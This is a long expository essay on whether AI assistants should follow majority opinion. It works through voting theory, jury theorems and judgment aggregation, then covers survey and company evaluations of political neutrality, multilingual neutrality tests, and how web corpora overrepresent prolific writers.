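With three or more options, people can also disagree about how to count the votes. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options. Nine put B first, eight A and six C, so B is the most common first choice. An instant run-off removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, puts C ahead with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.

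Majority preferences between pairs of options form a cycle. A beats B, as in the run-off, B beats C by 13 votes to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Whichever option a model recommended, a majority of voters would have preferred a specific alternative. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of problem is not limited to majority voting. Any rule for ranking three or more options that respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair using only people's preferences between those two, must either fail to produce a consistent ranking for some sets of votes or let one person dictate the result.

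### May's theorem

Between two options these difficulties disappear, and simple majority has a remarkable mathematical defence. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. In the notation that Hansen (2009) uses in lecture slides on the paper, person i's vote Dᵢ is 1 for one option, −1 for the other and 0 if the person is indifferent. A rule f turns everybody's votes into a result D, which is also 1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. May's conditions are:

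- Decisiveness: f gives exactly one result for every possible set of votes.
- Anonymity: if two people exchange votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everybody reverses their vote, the result reverses, so f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and one person moves towards it, that option wins.

The town's car ban shows why only majority rule meets these conditions. Suppose 500 adults are for the ban and 500 against. If everybody reverses their vote, the count is still 500 to 500, so anonymity requires the same result and neutrality requires the opposite one. Only a tie satisfies both. If one opponent then switches sides, positive responsiveness requires the ban to win, and it must keep winning as more opponents switch, including at 600 to 400.

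Neutrality in May's sense is a property of the procedure. A rule that requires a two-thirds vote to change anything is not neutral, because it favours the status quo. But a neutral procedure can still produce a partisan result. A model that tells all 1,000 residents to support the ban has applied May's rule correctly, but it has still taken a side in every answer.

May's neutrality matches one condition of impartiality, that swapping the sides should swap their treatment. But positive responsiveness requires favouring a view because more people hold it, and impartiality rules that out. A rule that always declared a tie would be decisive, anonymous and neutral, and would fail only positive responsiveness. So the theorem gives a developer no reason to follow the majority instead of taking no side. It shows that if a choice between two options should depend on how many people support each, majority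 rule is the fair way to make it. Someone can accept the proof and still think that majority opinion should decide referendums but not an assistant's answers.

May's theorem doesn't support mirroring either. A model that favours the ban in 60 per cent of its answers isn't decisive, because it gives different results for the same votes. The theorem also doesn't support counting online posts. If a resident who posts fifty times a week and one who never posts took on each other's opinions, the count would change, which violates the theorem's anonymity condition.

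### When a majority is evidence

The other main argument for majorities is that they tend to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first version in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. The question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is more than half, and one voter's being right tells you nothing about whether another is. For an odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right is

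P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. This chance rises with n and approaches certainty. It does so quickly even if each voter is only slightly better than a coin, but if each is slightly worse, it falls just as quickly.

| Independent voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 45% of the time |
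|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Suppose a model's developer finds 1,001 posts on a question and counts each as a vote. If 1,001 people wrote them independently, and each had a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is almost certainly right. If 11 people each repeated their own view in 91 posts, there are only 11 independent judgments, and the majority has a 63 per cent chance of being right. If one person wrote 501 of the posts, that person's opinion decides the majority, which then has a 55 per cent chance of being right.

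Counting authors instead of posts helps, but authors who have never read each other may still rely on the same evidence, such as a story in a newspaper they all read. Suppose the shared evidence on some question is sound 75 per cent of the time and misleading otherwise, and each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right when it is sound and a 40 per cent chance when it is misleading. Each person is then right 55 per cent of the time overall, as before. But the majority of a large crowd is nearly always right when the evidence is sound and nearly always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 75 per cent of the time, however many more people join. The encyclopedia describes a more general theorem with the same implication, that a large majority is at best about as reliable as the evidence its members share.

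Taken literally, Condorcet's theorem also implies far too much confidence. If the town's 1,000 adults judged independently and were each right 55 per cent of the time, and they split 600 to 400, the odds that the larger camp was right would be (0.55/0.45)²⁰⁰, or more than 10¹⁷ to one. The encyclopedia calls it untenable to think that huge groups are infallible, and suggests treating any theorem that implies this as an argument against the theorem's own premises.

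*Epistemic Democracy* extends Condorcet's reasoning to votes among several options, so it can also support the most common view when no view has a majority. The correct option is the most likely to win if each independent voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. If voters choose the correct option 35 per cent of the time and the two wrong ones 33 and 32 per cent of the time, the correct option comes first in roughly seven out of ten polls of 1,001 voters, and more often in larger polls. So a view that 65 per cent reject can still be the best guess. But one prolific author or one misleading article can easily erase a two-point lead.

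All these theorems apply only if a correct answer exists before anyone votes. There is a correct answer to whether the ban would reduce pollution. It is controversial whether moral questions have one, though the encyclopedia notes that a standard society had already settled on would be enough. A more common problem, according to the encyclopedia, is that voters may be answering different questions. If 600 residents say yes because a ban would suit them, each may be right about that, but their votes are not 600 judgments that the ban is best for the town.

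### Legitimate decisions and true opinions

The town can't both ban cars and allow them, so it needs a way to decide that the losers will accept, such as a fair vote. If the ban wins, its opponents have a duty to park elsewhere, but not to believe that the ban is a good idea. They can keep arguing against it and try to repeal it. An assistant that answers "yes, ban them" because the majority favors a ban is claiming that the ban is a good idea, but a vote only gives the town authority to act.

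*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) makes a related distinction between the legitimacy of a process for choosing norms and the quality of the norms it produces. It points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin as defending the same distinction for courts. He thought political decisions should mostly respect majority opinion, but judges should give more weight to justice when the rights of minorities are at stake.

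Defenders of a majority default can correctly reply that anyone who overrules the majority is only relying on another opinion. This is a good reason for a developer not to substitute its own views. But a developer that doubts its own judgment can usually have the model set out both views instead of endorsing the majority's.

Majority opinion online lacks even the legitimacy of a vote. Nobody told the people posting that they were voting, checked whether they were eligible or limited each of them to one post. People who wrote about parking in 2014, for example, did not agree to let their posts determine what an assistant tells their neighbours.

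### Mill on prevailing opinion

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against deferring to majorities in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people needed protection from "the tyranny of the prevailing opinion and feeling" as well as from tyrannical officials, because social pressure reaches further into everyday life and leaves fewer means of escape. He wrote that a moral opinion without reasons is just one person's preference, and that one supported only by other people sharing it is "many people's liking instead of one".

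Mill's objection to silencing dissenters doesn't apply directly to a model that states the majority's view, because the model doesn't punish anyone for disagreeing and users can ask for the other side. His account of how people correct their mistakes is more relevant. He thought we are entitled to trust an opinion only if it has stood up to criticism, and that even people who are sure of their view should not decide a question for others without letting them hear the contrary case. A model that gives only the majority's view comes close to doing this to every user who doesn't think to ask for the other side. If millions of people consult the same few models, the contrary case may also become harder to find elsewhere.

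Mill also wrote that the will of the people in practice means the will of "the most numerous or the most active part of the ...", or of those who succeed in passing for the majority. Online, the most active part is easy to mistake for the most numerous, because a corpus contains nothing from people who don't write.

He added that most of us defer to "the world", meaning the part of it we meet, such as our party, church or class. The same causes that make someone a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Aligning a model raises a similar problem. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) points out that a model aligned with one population's moral preferences is misaligned with those of others by the same measure, and cites a study of 19 models that found weak agreement with most countries' measured preferences.

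Majorities also change over time, and a corpus mixes text from different periods. Suppose a third of the text on some policy dates from a time when 20 per cent of writers supported it, and the rest is recent, when 60 per cent do. Support in the whole corpus is about 47 per cent. A model that followed the corpus majority would oppose the policy, although most people writing now favour it. Using only recent text would fix this, but the developer would have to decide what counts as recent, and the model's view might look just as dated in twenty years.

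### Majorities that contradict themselves

Even at one time and place, the majority's opinions may contradict one another. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with a court of three judges. By law, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
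| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority judgments are inconsistent even though each judge's own judgments are consistent. Two judges find a contract and two find a breach, but two deny liability, which follows from those findings together. Different pairs of judges form the majorities on contract and breach, and only Judge 3 belongs to both. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so, but all three workers reject giving up the pay rise.

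The town could divide in the same way, with a third of its adults sharing each judge's views. A model that followed the majority would then tell one resident that traffic pollution in the centre is dangerous, another that a ban would remove most of it, and a third resident that a ban would not remove most of any dangerous pollution. Each would get the majority view, and they would notice the contradiction only if they compared answers.

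List and Pettit prove that other methods share this fault with majority voting. They require a rule to work for every combination of consistent individual judgments, give each person equal weight and treat every question the same way. No such rule can guarantee collective judgments that cover every question, are consistent and include everything that follows from them.

They also describe ways to avoid this inconsistency, each with a limitation. A group can vote only on the premises and deduce the rest, which would make the defendant liable, but people may disagree about which questions are the premises. Or the group can rely on its members' disagreements following a pattern, in which the members can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of people, the majority's answers then match those of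 the person in the middle, so the majority is consistent if that person is.

A group can also avoid contradicting itself by requiring more than a bare majority and leaving some questions open. With k linked questions, it endorses an answer only if more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept it. Fewer than one in k members then reject any given endorsed answer, so at least one member accepts them all, and if that member's beliefs are consistent, so are the group's answers. Support must exceed two thirds with three questions and 90 per cent with ten. None of the court's majorities exceeds two thirds, so the court would decide none of its three questions under this rule.

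Online opinion makes the problem worse. The people who post about asthma are mostly different from those who post about parking, so the majorities on two linked questions may have no members in common. There may be no one who holds the resulting set of views. The same risk applies to documents that set out how models should behave. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes a constitution that Anthropic drew up with members of the public, who voted on statements one at a time. The process kept the principles that majorities chose and left out minority views, but such a vote doesn't ensure that the chosen principles are consistent with each other.

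### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that a developer can't avoid making moral choices by having an AI follow the majority, because there is no single collective view to find. Somebody has to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement) and how to combine the results (aggregation). The AI can't settle these questions by consulting society, because it would already need the answers to know whom to consult and how. American women, for example, first got the vote through a decision made by men who could already vote.

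Each choice can change the result. About a quarter of humanity was under 15 when Baum wrote, and young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so excluding children may shift the majority on those questions. On measurement, he cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6 per cent, which means valuing the future slightly more than the present, to infinity, which means not valuing it at all. Much of the spread seemed to come from differences in method. People also act against their stated opinions, like the environmentalist who drives fast. Training a model on what people post online relies on one measure of their opinions, and people may write things there that they wouldn't tell a pollster or act on.

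Baum's example of bad aggregation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from whoever talked to it, and a vocal minority soon taught it to be obscene. Baum compares this to voting early and often. He says that giving each person one vote might have worked better, though it can also lead to a tyranny of the majority. In the later *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, he warns that people could try to change a society's values, or its membership, to influence an AI that follows those values. If an assistant took its opinions from the majority of posts, anyone who could pay for fake accounts would have a reason to use them to sway it.

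Conitzer and colleagues are more optimistic, expecting social choice methods to make AI systems fairer, more accurate and more widely accepted. They also have tools for some of the problems Baum raises. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under several names. Some rules also resist exaggeration. If three people would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, the first can lower the average from 5 to 4 by claiming a rating of 0, but the median stays at 6. Both properties would be useful online, where people often exaggerate and can easily open a second account.

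But they argue for social choice, not for majority answers. On a controversial question, they write, fairness may count against always giving the same answer, because any single answer will leave out relevant considerations. They suggest letting the rule choose a probability distribution over answers, which resembles mirroring. They also suggest letting it choose a few answers that together represent what people want. The model could then list these, which resembles setting out several views.

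Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, side with Seth Baum, a different researcher, against Conitzer and colleagues. They argue that aggregating people's opinions moves the moral choices elsewhere, often to where they are harder to see. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this happens in preference training. A common training method ranks answers much as a Borda count would, though few of its users set out to choose a voting rule.

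These positions are more compatible than they sound. Developers can use social choice theory to see that similar options can split support when only first choices are counted, and that averaging rewards people who exaggerate. But they can't use it to decide whether children's views should count, or whether an assistant should express a collective opinion at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes a different starting point, in which people with conflicting values bargain over terms they can all accept instead of having their preferences added up.

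### Questions that suit a majority default

The case for following a majority is clearest for conventions, because what most people do determines the correct answer. If a visitor asks whether to tip in the town's cafés, or what a local word means, the model should give the answer most residents would give. Objections about truth don't apply, because there is no further fact for the residents to be wrong about. The model should stop defaulting to the majority where people dispute the convention itself, as they do with pronouns.

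Majorities are also useful on factual questions that many people could check for themselves and nobody has measured better, such as whether the market hall's side entrance has a step. Residents who have used the entrance are much more likely to be right than wrong, and their answers come from their own experience rather than a shared source. If the council has published a survey of the building, the model should use that instead.

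A third case arises when a group needs one decision and has agreed to settle it by vote. If the residents let a model manage the hall's heating and vote on the temperature, the model should set the temperature that wins. It can act on the group's authority without telling the people who voted for 18 degrees that they were wrong.

Even in these cases, the developer needs to count each person once, from a named population and on a stated date. The most common answer isn't enough if the other answers agree on something important, as they do about keeping the hall. The lead should also be larger than the poll's margin of error, which is about three percentage points either way for a random sample of 1,000. Where questions are linked, List and Pettit's higher thresholds are a sensible precaution. A tally of posts fails most of these tests, even if its result happens to be correct.

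The car ban doesn't belong to any of these classes while residents are still arguing about it. They disagree about values as well as facts, and they haven't asked a model to decide for them. If a resident insists on a very short answer, the model could report that most residents support the ban.

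## Whether opposing sides accept the same answer as fair

When a resident has time for a longer answer about the car ban, an impartial model can present the case for each side. The ban's supporters and opponents can judge whether that answer is fair better than the developer can. If both camps accept the same answer while still disagreeing about the ban, a company can measure impartiality and train for it. In American surveys, opposing sides mostly accept the same answers to questions about values. There is much less evidence from elsewhere.

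### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes asking people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view among others. Its standard, called maximum equal approval, is that approval from both sides should be high and equal.

Stray and colleagues later made the idea precise. They define s₁ and s₂ as the two sides' approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. They discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, where neither side's approval can rise without lowering the other's. They then choose the answer on this frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

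Suppose the town's residents have rated three answers to the question of whether to ban cars from the centre.

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | Average over 600 supporters and 400 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the ban | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Sets out both cases | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.652 |
| Says only that the question is difficult | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

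The vague answer has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both camps prefer the two-sided answer. The two-sided answer wins because its gap is far smaller than that of the answer arguing for the ban. Averaging over the whole town instead selects the answer arguing for the ban, because the larger camp approves of it so strongly. If there were 400 supporters and 600 opponents, the two-sided answer would have the higher average, 0.648 to 0.60. Maximum equal approval selects the two-sided answer in both cases because it doesn't depend on the size of the camps, as impartiality requires.

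However, the rule does not quite treat the two sides equally. It equalises how satisfied they are, so a side that is harder to please gets more influence. Suppose the opponents distrust AI and rate every answer 0.10 lower. The two-sided answer now scores 0.66 and 0.54. An answer that tilts towards the opponents drops from 0.58 and 0.70 to 0.58 and 0.60, and now wins. The opponents get a more favourable answer because they distrust the model, and an organised group could get the same result by giving low ratings on purpose.

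### Testing the definition on American issues

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans over values, such as abortion, deportation and school vouchers. For each issue, they searched past polls for a standard question that captured the main disagreement. For gun control, they adapted one that pollsters had asked in 39 surveys since 1993, about whether protecting gun rights or controlling gun ownership matters more. Participants answered these questions, and their answers determined which side they were counted on.

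This is better than dividing people by party, because most participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions on the issues they saw. Opinions about labour unions and the death penalty hardly followed the usual left-right divide.

The researchers took 200 prompts from Reddit, ten for each issue, and edited them lightly. Some were neutral ("Should Abortion be legal?") and others took a side ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?"). Five models answered each prompt in about 150 words with no instructions about balance. For each prompt, GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer that condensed those two into paragraphs of equal length, bringing the total to 1,600 answers.

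The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each read four answers on different issues without knowing which model had written them. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. A score of 0.68 lies between "neither agree nor disagree" (0.50) and "agree" (0.75), and doesn't mean that 68 per cent of people approved.

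| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on which it came out best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
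| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The balanced answers scored best on 12 of the 20 issues, and the gap between the sides averaged less than 5 per cent. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Each side's approval was only 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for an answer that argued that side's case, a drop of less than 10 per cent.

With these scores, the choice between equal approval and average approval matters less than it did in the town. A company that averaged everybody's ratings would still choose the balanced answer unless roughly three quarters of people were on the same side, because people dislike an answer that argues against them much more than they like one that argues for them.

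The default answers leaned liberal for every model except Grok. Grok's gap was small partly because opposite leanings averaged out, with its answers suiting liberals better on abortion and conservatives better on deportation. Both sides also liked the balanced answers more than Grok's defaults so, much like the vague answer about cars, the defaults fell short of the frontier on all but one issue in 20.

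### When balance costs approval

On abortion, however, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for one on their side, and on moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 per cent lower. Each side always got one paragraph, so Stray and colleagues think these people objected to seeing the other side at all. That is probably part of the explanation. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". But paragraphs of equal length can still contain arguments of unequal quality, which people may also have objected to, and the approval ratings can't separate the two explanations.

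Participants strongly disliked 4 per cent of the balanced answers, compared with 14 per cent of the one-sided ones. Yet 45 per cent of the comments on the disliked balanced answers called them one-sided or unbalanced. Researchers call this the hostile media effect, in which people with strong opinions see even-handed coverage as biased against them, so no wording is likely to satisfy everybody.

Agreement that an answer was "fair" was at most 2 per cent lower for balanced answers than for answers arguing only people's own side. This should reassure a company worried about losing customers, but it also means that people find an answer that argues only for them about as fair as one that includes their opponents' views. One side's opinion that an answer is fair is therefore weak evidence of impartiality, and the method depends on asking both sides.

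On average, fewer than 20 people read each answer, so the results are much better for comparing kinds of answer than for identifying the best wording. A single model wrote all the balanced answers following a fixed plan, and other formats might do better. Participants also could not ask follow-up questions.

### Perceived slant and coverage of views

An earlier American survey asked people about political slant instead of approval. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 people rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant and trusted the answers more. This supports the finding that models can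 give balanced answers but often don't by default.

Westwood and his colleagues found that people saw xAI's Grok models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's, but the later survey found almost no average lean in Grok. The surveys used different versions of Grok and different questions, so the results may differ because the model changed or because people approve of answers they consider slanted.

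Low slant is also easier to achieve than high approval. As Stray and colleagues point out, a refusal may have no slant but still please neither side. A scale that runs from Democrat to Republican can't show that an answer has left out a view neither party holds.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for such omissions. They had 1,208 Americans each write their views on some of 60 questions and vote on one another's statements. They then used the votes to group people with similar opinions. An answer covers a group's view if the group's members rate the answer at least 4 out of 5, on average, for representing their perspective. A model's score is the average share of groups it covers.

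The researchers found six opinion groups on gun control. An answer that represents only the 61 per cent of participants who want stricter laws and the 5 per cent with a mixed position covers two of the six groups, so it scores 0.33. If groups are weighted by size, the same answer scores 0.66. Weighting by size counts each person equally instead of each position, so choosing between the weighted and unweighted scores is close to choosing between mirroring and impartiality.

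The eight models' unweighted average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to only 0.69. These were all default answers, so the results don't show how well a model would do if asked to include more views.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with Westwood's slant ratings. Models that covered more views tended to be rated as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. The researchers see a potential trade-off, since a bland answer can avoid offending anyone while representing few people. That is plausible, but with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

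Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can look more pluralistic simply by adding views, including some that people don't hold. An answer that listed twenty positions on gun control might achieve high coverage by including the views of all six groups, but be useless to readers. Approval ratings can penalise such an answer, because readers may dislike its length or seeing their view listed beside others they object to.

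### Tests by AI companies

Large surveys are slow and expensive, so companies usually have another model grade the answers. The paired test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

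The ranking is less reliable than the idea behind the test. Anthropic gave the Claude models standing instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude also graded its own replies, though GPT-5 agreed with its judgments on 92 per cent of a sample. In a similar test, human graders agreed only 85 per cent of the time. The models' higher agreement may mean that they apply the rules more carefully, or that they make the same mistakes.

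Graders can also disagree about what counts as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of replies that GPT-5, one of two graders, rated as even-handed even though one reply, while apparently helpful and neutral, hadn't done what the user asked. The two graders disagreed most when grading Llama 4.

Paired requests directly test whether a model treats both sides equally, including whether it will help each side with an essay or a joke, which the surveys mostly miss. But a model that wrote equally weak essays for both sides would pass, and the test can't show whether either side would recognise its own case in the result.

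OpenAI tests how a model responds to the user's political slant. It wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 scored the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing personal opinions, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30 per cent lower than those of their predecessors. Charged liberal questions distorted the answers more than charged conservative ones. Stray and colleagues, who used this range of questions in their survey, also found lower approval when the prompt was charged.

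OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. People mostly ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so this figure is a poor measure of how often its political answers are biased. OpenAI also graded the responses by its own account of objectivity, which the public may not share. In the approval survey, GPT-5.4, a later model than those in OpenAI's test, had the largest gap between the two sides of any default, at 0.12.

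### The same request in 16 languages

The company tests and the American surveys don't show whether a model that is balanced in English is also balanced in other languages. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. On each topic and in each language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell each model's arguments for the position from its arguments against it, then used the classifier to place the neutral passages between the two. They call the average placement the neutral point.

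The neutral point changed with the language. Of the variation that followed a consistent pattern, language accounted for 62 per cent and the choice of model for 12 per cent. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer couldn't fix the problem with one correction per language. The models shifted in similar ways, so users couldn't avoid the problem by switching models.

However, the consistent pattern accounted for only 12 per cent of the total variation. The other 88 per cent was between passages in the same language, on the same topic and by the same model, and came mainly from differences in prompt wording. For a single user, the phrasing of a question may therefore matter more than its language.

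Some of the apparent effect of language may come from translation, because the researchers used only one machine translation of each phrase. Swapping near-synonyms within a language moved the neutral point by 0.163 on their scale, while changing the language moved it by 0.284. A second, independent set of translations would give a better estimate of how much of the shift is due to the language itself.

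In a separate test, a grader compared 12,318 pairs of passages for and against the same position and judged 14.5 per cent of the pairs uneven. The worst topics were gender, immigration and climate change, and the passages in favour were nearly always treated better. Another grader judged only about 3 per cent uneven, though the same topics were still the worst.

Amayuelas and colleagues measured neutrality against each model's own arguments for the two sides, which avoids imposing an American idea of the centre on Thailand or Kenya. But if a model argues one side badly in Swahili, the midpoint between its two sides isn't fair. Three people checked passages in four of the languages, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the classifier's. They judged which way a passage leaned, not whether people on both sides would accept it.

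### Approval and accuracy

Both sides can approve of an answer that is factually wrong, even on a question of value, because most such questions also involve facts. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, so an answer with high approval from both sides should tend to be accurate. They leave testing this to future work.

Their expectation is reasonable when an error helps one side at the other's expense, but it fails when both sides like the error. Suppose everyone in the town believes shops in the centre are losing customers. Supporters of the car ban blame the traffic and opponents blame the parking charges, but the shops' accounts show steady sales. An answer that reports the accounts will annoy both sides, so a model aiming for maximum equal approval has a reason to leave the accounts out.

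The rule also works badly when only one side is mistaken. If many opponents of the ban believe that exhaust fumes are harmless, correcting them lowers their approval, and the easiest way to close the approval gap between the two sides is to soften the correction. Developers could avoid both problems by checking answers for accuracy first and comparing approval only among those that pass. Someone would then have to decide which facts are settled, and as Hall told Harrison, that can change over time.

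### More sides than two

When a survey divides people into two sides, someone with a mixed position has to join one of them, and that side's average can hide their dissatisfaction. The approval survey had two positions on gun control, whereas the survey of coverage found six.

Stray and colleagues suggest identifying the sides from data on people's opinions. If an answer has room for k positions, a suitable method of grouping the opinions of n people guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least n/k people. In the town of 1,000 residents, an answer about traffic with room for four positions would represent any such group of 250. The five residents who would also ban bicycles would be guaranteed a place only if the answer had room for 200 positions, and Stray thinks the practical limit may be three to five.

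The number of supporters determines only whether a group has a say in judging if an answer is fair, and a group just below the threshold has none. Stray also warns that somebody could plant text in a model's training data to make a fringe position look popular enough to qualify.

### Evidence from outside the United States

Americans rated the answers in all three surveys, and both companies built their tests mainly around American politics. Researchers elsewhere can use their own issues, sides and raters, so they don't have to adopt an American standard.

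Testing whether opposing sides accept the same answer as fair is harder when they live in different countries. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar, who asked language models which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to and got different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani. To establish that an answer is neutral, Armenian and Azerbaijani panels would both have to rate it in translation. If one population tends to give higher ratings, the panels' ratings could differ even when they are equally satisfied.

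To test whether the method works outside the United States, researchers could repeat the approval survey in several countries, including some with more than two large political camps. They should take the issues and the sides from local polls and have native speakers write the prompts. If some answer scored above 0.60 with every side on most issues, as happened in the United States, that would be strong evidence that the method works elsewhere. If even the best answer scored below 0.50 with one side on many issues, the original result would seem specific to the United States.

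The claim about accuracy needs a separate experiment. Researchers could insert factual errors into some answers, including errors that both sides would like, and see whether approval falls. They could also have bilingual people rate a model's answers to the same question in both languages, without showing them the two versions together. If ratings from the two sides diverged in one language but not the other, developers would need to test each language separately.

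## Why the text on the web does not match what people think

A survey puts the same questions to everyone in its sample and counts each person once. The text in a corpus comes from people who chose whether to write, what to write about and how often. Companies then collect some of that text and discard much of what they collect. Any of these steps can overrepresent some views, so a view's share of the corpus may be far from its share of the population.

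### From an opinion to a corpus

As before, p(v) is the share of a population that holds view v. Four more quantities determine how much of a corpus expresses that view:

- w(v), the fraction of the people holding the view who write about it at all
- n(v), the average number of documents each of those writers produces
- c(v), the fraction of those documents that a crawler collects (a crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically)
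- f(v), the fraction of the collected documents that filters keep

If people write what they believe and each document expresses one view, the view's share of the corpus is

t(v) = p(v)·w(v)·n(v)·c(v)·f(v) ÷ Σ p(u)·w(u)·n(u)·c(u)·f(u), summed over every view u.

If the product w·n·c·f is the same for every view, each view's share of the corpus matches its share of the population. If the product is five times as large for one view as for its rival, the corpus contains five times as much text per person who holds that view as per person who holds the rival.

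Suppose the town's 600 supporters of the car ban and 360 of its 400 opponents write one post each about the ban, and the other 40 opponents write 50 posts each. Of the 2,960 posts, 2,360 oppose the ban. Opponents are 40 per cent of the residents but write about 80 per cent of the posts. The 40 prolific opponents are 4 per cent of the town, and if all the posts are about the same length, they write about two thirds of the text.

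### Counting posts, authors and residents

The balance of opinion in the town depends on what one counts and on who stays silent, so the table includes a second case in which 300 of the supporters never write anything.

| What is counted | Everybody writes | 300 supporters never write |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 20% for, 80% against | 11% for, 89% against |
| Authors | 60% for, 40% against | 43% for, 57% against |
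| Residents | 60% for, 40% against | 60% for, 40% against |

A developer who could identify the authors might keep only one post from each, which would restore the true split of opinion if everybody writes. A looser cap may not be enough. With a cap of ten posts per author, opponents still write 56 per cent of the remaining posts, and they keep their majority at any cap above six.

If 300 supporters never write, most posts will still oppose the ban even when each person is capped at one post. The cap makes n equal for the two camps but does not change w, because the silent supporters have no posts to keep. The developer could give extra weight to the posts of supporters who do write, but would first have to know how many supporters were silent. Only a survey of the residents could establish that, and the same survey would directly measure how many residents support the ban.

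Developers often can't count how many people wrote a set of web texts, because many pages don't name an author, a person can write under several names, and an account may belong to a company. Choosing a reference population includes deciding whether to match posts, authors or residents. A developer may have good reasons to count posts, but a count of posts doesn't measure public opinion.

### Who writes about politics online

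The 40 opponents write 50 times as much as their neighbours, a ratio not far from the one the Pew Research Center found on Twitter, now X. In *A small group of prolific users*, Hughes (2019) reports an analysis of public tweets by American adults between June 2018 and June 2019. Pew classed people as prolific political tweeters if they wrote at least ten tweets that year, at least a quarter of which mentioned national politics. These people were 6 per cent of American adults with public accounts but wrote 73 per cent of the tweets about national politics. On average, each wrote about 42 times as many such tweets as other users, and the median user wrote none.

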